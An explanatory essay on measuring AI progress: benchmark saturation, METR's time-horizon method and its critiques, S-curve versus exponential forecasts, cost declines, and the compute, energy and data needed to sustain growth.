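Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Kaliaperumal, early tests of language understanding, such as GLUE, became saturated within about two years of their introduction. MMLU took longer. Its best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 91.8% for o1, past the 89.8% that its creators estimated for human experts. Some benchmark sites now leave it out of their rankings.

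In August 2026 Kaliaperumal expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate within about a year, but it was already close to saturation. Four models from three companies had scored between 93% and 97% in July. The benchmark had become barely useful for distinguishing the best models in less than two years, compared with about four for MMLU.

Some harder tests have lasted even less time. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments where it must work out what to do. The record was 7.8% until July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't fully comparable, because Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and MindStudio notes that the older models on OpenAI's chart had less favourable conditions.

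A benchmark that saturates within a year or two can't measure several generations of models in a row. It also understates the latest models, since a score of 99% sets only a lower limit on ability. To follow a long trend, analysts have to keep adding harder tests, and they then depend on the method that links the old tests to the new ones.

### Scores and useful work

Better scores are worth paying for only if they carry over to other tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but the gain carried over only partly to Witness, a separate set of puzzles held back from training. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles.

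Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between capability scores and performance at real work by giving models its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standards the organisation applies to people. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A second round followed in November, after both companies had released new versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are roughly the same. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's update raised its average by 17 points, while OpenAI's left its average unchanged.

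In research, the models failed in ways that a test with fixed answers would rarely catch. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor.

These tasks all come from one organisation, and other tests of professional work rank the two models in the opposite order. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, but the nine missing tasks are unlikely to explain such different results. The two tests probably disagree because they reward different skills.

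The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and measures how often human judges find the work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best success rate has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, even though GPT-5.5 is about a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on the ECI. A modest gain on the ECI can also go with a large gain in finished work. Fable 5 is less than 5 ECI points ahead of either model but completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5.

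Even a perfect score on such projects wouldn't mean that a model could do the whole job, because much of professional work consists of deciding what the task should be. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of this kind, including the Remote Labor Index, and finds that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

OpenAI has compared benchmark scores with customers' usage. Its economists checked whether the departments whose kind of work saw the largest GDPval score gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 also shifted more of their requests to frontier models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, which OpenAI takes as a sign that benchmarks can help forecast usage. But with so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

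## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Unlike benchmark scores, working time has a natural unit. METR's chart shows task length doubling at fairly regular intervals, which makes the chart the nearest thing in AI to Moore's chart of transistor counts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* also compares the two.

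### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

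Models then attempt the same tasks, with software that gives them tools and lets them work in many steps. METR runs each task six times per model and looks for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. This is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time, where going from one minute to two is as large a step as going from one hour to two.

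Suppose an older model has a horizon of one hour, a newer one has a horizon of two hours, and k is 1 for both. The odds of success are then h / t.

| Task length for a person | Older model (h = 1 hour) | Newer model (h = 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR starts with the observed successes and failures and finds the curve that fits them best. The same curve gives the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time, which is 15 minutes for the older model here.

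A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that is easy to divide up. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons over time. Its estimates of the doubling time have fallen, but they cover different years and tasks.

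| Published | Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | Revised | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | Revised | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| November 2026 | New, harder set | public models | about 3.6 months | 10× |

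METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and gave the first estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

The fall from 165 to 131 days comes mainly from the new tasks. When METR retested existing models, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Between the same two models, the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this made little difference.

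The 196-day figure is a weak test of how the new tasks affect the longer trend, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old results in both calculations.

However, newer models seem to have improved faster. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 165 days for those released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. Adding models to the revised set changed the doubling time little at first. By April 2026, according to Poleg, the doubling time in METR's data was 188 days overall and 129 days for models released since 2023.

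*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest doubling time, 3.6 months. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two endpoints imply a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than the fitted 3.6. The fitted figure is about 110 days, almost the same as the earlier estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024, so it needn't mean that progress sped up again during 2026.

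*WeirdML Time Horizons* independently applied METR's approach to the WeirdML machine-learning tasks, using a language model's estimates of how long people would take. It found a similar growth rate but much longer horizons. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), but GPT-4's was 24 minutes, compared with less than four minutes on METR's revised task set, and GPT-5's was 14.5 hours, compared with 3.6 hours. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because they depend heavily on the tasks and on who estimates their length.

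### What a doubling means

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but METR had measured a doubling in task length. A length of time can meaningfully double, unlike an index score. That doesn't make the newer model in the example above twice as good as the older one. Its success rate is 9 to 17 percentage points higher, depending on the task.

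METR's curve depends only on the ratio of t to h. On a logarithmic scale, that ratio becomes the difference between a task's level and a model's, which is also how the Epoch Capabilities Index works. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on that index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or 131 days. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. METR's test can show repeated doublings because its tasks range from seconds to many hours, whereas a test whose tasks all took about an hour could not.

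Tadepalli cites a theory by Toby Ord that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each unit of time a person would need to do the task. If so, a model with twice the horizon fails half as often per hour of human work. The theory is only a rough fit, because it predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, while METR found it to be about a fifth.

The practical value of a longer horizon depends on how much more work it lets models complete. Tadepalli estimates from METR's task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the AI research that people still have to do. If 10% of the work remained, the next doubling would automate 6% of the total and the one after that only 2.4%. His estimate has a wide range, from roughly 30% to 73% per doubling, and it assumes that a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.

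### Few measured times for long tasks

The revised set has 31 tasks that take humans at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, compared with six in the original set. The lengths of the other long tasks are estimates, so the measurements are weakest for the tasks that now matter most in comparing the best models.

These estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are about 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the task set was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

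METR agrees that it needs more long tasks. Doubling their number cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In May 2026 METR began warning that readings above 16 hours on the revised set were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which make a reading of 27 hours possible.

Critics also object to how METR measured the time people take. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the group of people timed was small, biased and drawn from METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled contractors, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It concedes that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, because the contractors start with little context. A two-hour task is better understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Counting only successful attempts could make the times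 too short, if the people who fail would have needed longer.

If every task time were overestimated by the same factor, all horizons would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the longer tasks, however, would change the doubling time. For example, if GPT-5's true horizon were half the estimate and GPT-4's estimate were correct, the doubling time between them would be 178 days instead of 148.

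Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time shouldn't be used to measure difficulty at all. METR's results partly support this objection. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone can't explain this variation. But the curve only requires longer tasks to be harder for models on average, and they are.

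### Half the time is not often enough

A model that fails half the time isn't much use unless its results are easy to check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. Even if they do, a customer who needs reliable work still has to plan around a much shorter horizon.

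### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so we can't infer a model's horizon in law or accounting from a 27-hour horizon in software.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score each one, and none involves working with other people or competing with other AI agents. Few have tight resource limits or severe consequences for mistakes. METR listed these differences in its original paper and found that models did much worse on messier tasks. In a separate study, listed in its *Notes*, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's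 tests.

The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

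OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded on tasks of different lengths from its researchers' real work in March and October 2026. The last two rows below come from applying METR's curve to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
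| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. But Naam reaches a similar result, with an 80% horizon of nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR's assumption that reliability improves in step with the 50% horizon may therefore not hold in ordinary work.

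The 50% horizon in OpenAI's data is also about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Some of that gap may come from how each organisation counts time. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so they need fewer hours for the same task than METR's contractors would, and Naam cites estimates of up to a tenfold difference. The kind of work also matters, as OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

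### How much came from better methods

Developers were increasing training compute throughout this period, so longer horizons partly reflect larger budgets. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that about 46% of the growth came from better methods and the rest from more compute. He allows for the share from better methods to be between 31% and 71%.

These shares apply on a log scale, so the two contributions multiply. With a doubling every 131 days, the horizon grows 6.9-fold a year, with a factor of about 2.4 from better methods and about 2.8 from compute. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the horizon would double about every nine months instead of every 4.3. Across Tadepalli's range, the doubling time would be between 6 and 14 months. The real slowdown could be worse, because the savings from scale-dependent methods would stop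 growing too.

The share of growth that comes from better methods may have changed recently, at least at Anthropic. METR found that scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and that it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If compute contributed as much as before and methods supplied all the extra growth, the methods share would have risen from 46% to about 72%. However, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

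## Forecasts from these trends, tested against later results

Forecasting from a past trend assumes that the same curve will continue. A good fit to past data is weak evidence for this, because an exponential curve and an S-shaped one look almost the same until the S-curve nears its ceiling.

Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour today. In the table, x is a horizon that doubles every period, and each S-curve has the value Kx / (K + x), where K is its ceiling.

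| Periods from now | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 hours | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 91 | 506 |

The exponential and the S-curve differ by at most 14% after four periods and by a factor of 11 after ten. An S-curve starts to bend at half its ceiling, where it is still only a factor of two below the exponential. The uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than a factor of two. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

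One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves to its data is that, with only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But for the same reason, the early data can't rule out a ceiling.

### The Wharton S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. The authors, from the Wharton School and the University of Pennsylvania's computer science department, used METR's original results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted this curve:

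horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and position. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. That date and METR's results for the same models imply a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the two curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes respectively. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors measured in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, because older models had very short horizons (GPT-2's was only two seconds).

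Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, with a fitted turning point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and levels off after the last turning point. On this view, which doesn't depend on the fitted dates, the exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs whose gains each level off, so it lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

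They said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The title of their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much less cautious.

### What later models scored

METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the paper. The estimate was above the paper's implied ceiling, although its confidence interval included the ceiling.

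METR tested later models on its revised tasks. The newest models in the Wharton sample had scored 37% to 55% higher on these than on the original tasks, so the ceiling of three and a half hours corresponds to about five hours on the new scale. The table compares this ceiling with two exponential forecasts that start from GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025.

| Forecast | April 2026 | November 2026 |
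|---|---|---|
| Wharton S-curve, at most | about 5 hours | about 5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| METR's result | at least 16 hours | up to 27 hours |

The April result is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, which excludes the S-curve's ceiling. The November figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is only roughly comparable because it comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. It falls between the two exponential forecasts, which by then differed by a factor of almost three.

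The paper was refuted less quickly than some people claimed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic debunked it "in real time" by releasing new models on the day it appeared. But METR didn't publish horizons for those models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, until 20 February, and only Opus 4.6 set a record, at 12 hours. Among OpenAI's models alone, the horizon fell from 6 hours 34 minutes in December to 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4 in March.

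In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the Wharton curve first in a "hall of fame" of mistaken S-curves. The runners-up are repeated forecasts that growth in solar power would level off the following year, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends, but objects to assuming that it ends at the moment of the analysis. However, he treats the Wharton curve as a prediction, and Ge and colleagues had said it wasn't one.

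He also proposes a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of ending within the next s years:

chance of ending = s / (T + s)

Alexander counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on the start date. The same formula gives 47% for the faster trend that began with reasoning models in September 2024, a little over two years ago.

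So far, other forecasts of a slowdown have also been too early. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November, METR's time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, although the forecast period runs through 2027. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and a month later thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

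### Eight curves and four measures

A fairer way to test a forecasting method is to withhold the later data. Epoch AI did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

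For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data:

| Curve | Shape of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break that the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
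| Power law | Acceleration at a rate set by a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Gains that grow by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

A straight line for METR's measure means exponential growth in the horizon itself, because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm.

The first fit used only a few models, up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the capabilities index. The researchers measured how far each curve missed the results of the next six months, then added one data point, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this through the data. They also tried other forecast lengths and four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. To test whether the rankings were stable, they checked if removing a small part of the data would change which curve ranked first.

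Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. The WeirdML index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily miss a change of pace.

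Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

The study is better evidence that progress accelerated in the past than of how it will continue. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have favoured an S-curve. The winning curve also relies on hindsight, since nobody forecasting in early 2024 knew that reasoning models would arrive that September. Another change as large could make today's best curve too high or too low.

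### How far a horizon can be extrapolated

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 131 days, that would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short.

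METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the statistical method lower the recent 50% horizons but leave them within the published intervals. The choice of tasks affects the horizons more than these changes do.

Even if the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

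They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the current tasks take at most about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. Horizons could rise sharply after a small gain in ability if tasks of 30 to 300 hours are about equally hard, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty rises more steeply there. Moore's chart didn't have this problem, because an engineer can count transistors directly.

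Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that even an accurate forecast of the horizon may predict useful work poorly. Naam makes the same objection to the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Tenfold cheaper every year

Appenzeller claimed in November 2024, and Altman in February 2025, that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, which would be 32-fold in eighteen months. The table compares this claim with prices since then, using figures from Zhu, Epoch AI, and Roodman and Bye.

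| What was priced | Period | Fall at tenfold a year | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model above the January 2025 median in ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 32× | 2× |
| Tokens from the cheapest model above the 75th percentile | January 2025 to July 2026 | 32× | 3.5× |
| A score of about 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | 4.6× | 3× |
| A question on GPQA Diamond at 75% accuracy | early 2025 to mid-2026 | up to 32× | 725× |

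Appenzeller's claim about the price per token has failed so far, though he had warned that the decline might slow. Altman's claim about the cost of using a given level of AI has held up better, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. But Roodman and Bye chose the example in the last row to illustrate the trend, so it probably makes the claim look more accurate than it is.

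Roodman's broader series supports a tenfold rule for recently reached abilities but not for older ones, whose prices fall more slowly. Applying the rule to GPT-4's level of ability today would therefore probably overestimate how fast its price will fall. Altman's later forecast, that GPT-5.2's level could become 100 times cheaper by the end of 2027, can't be checked yet.

### What could justify the word "law"

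METR's chart may be becoming a target for AI developers, as Moore's law was for chipmakers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips hoping to keep the curve rising. A shared target can sustain investment, but it also gives developers a reason to train models specifically for METR's tests, which would raise the curve without an equal gain in useful ability.

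An experience curve offers a more general justification, because it links cost to production instead of the calendar. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. The general form is

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

so each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.515, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 30%.

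*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy and colleagues, 2012) tested six such formulas on the cost records of 62 technologies, fitting each formula to the early part of a record and comparing its predictions with the later part. Wright's formula predicted best, but the generalised form of Moore's law, a constant percentage fall per year, was close behind. The results were similar because production of most of the technologies also grew exponentially, doubling at a roughly steady rate. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) used data on 51 products and technologies to turn Wright's formula into forecasts with a range of likely outcomes, and the ranges worked reasonably well.

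The two formulas give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose each doubling of output cuts costs by 30% and output quadruples every year. Costs then fall by about half each year (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), which also fits a calendar rule that costs halve annually. If output growth slows to one doubling a year, Wright's formula predicts a fall of only 30% a year, while the calendar rule still predicts a halving. Computing for language models has grown fast throughout their short history, so we can't tell from past prices alone which rule is right.

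### What has to keep growing

The falling cost of a fixed ability depends on better chips, better methods and competition between sellers, and doesn't directly require larger budgets. Lower margins can reduce prices only for a while. Anthropic's serving costs were 15% of its revenue in early 2026, so selling at that cost would cut its prices less than sevenfold, equal to about ten months of decline at tenfold a year.

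But the two trends are linked. If frontier models stopped improving, developers would have no new large models to distil and would gain less from improvements that depend on scale.

Sustaining the recent pace of frontier progress requires much more of every input, including money. Training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, and Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million in 2025. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring the cost of one run to about $260 billion, more than Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together invested in the third quarter of 2026. To fund such a run, investors would have to expect enormous revenue from a single model.

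The supply of chips may become a limit sooner. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would nearly double each year. If that share were 1% today, it would be about 50% in six years. Developers could use fewer chips by training for longer, but a run that takes years would delay the next model.

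Electricity use depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. If they did 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, a fivefold increase in compute over one year would still take 3.6 times as much energy. New power stations and grid connections can take years to build, so they have to be planned long before the chips arrive.

Data would also have to grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so using five times the compute each year calls for about 2.2 times the data (the square root of five), or 56 times as much after five years. People don't write new text nearly that fast, so developers would have to rely on text from other models, practice problems with checkable answers, or methods that learn more from the same data. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers have kept finding ways around data shortages, but that nobody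 knows how long they can keep doing so.

A shortage of one input would probably slow progress rather than stop it. Tadepalli estimates that better methods alone would still lengthen METR's time horizon at about half the recent pace.

Methods could also improve faster, as they seem to have done at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent speed-up to its use of its own AI in research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it. If the figure is right, better models now speed up AI research, and forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress could underestimate future progress.
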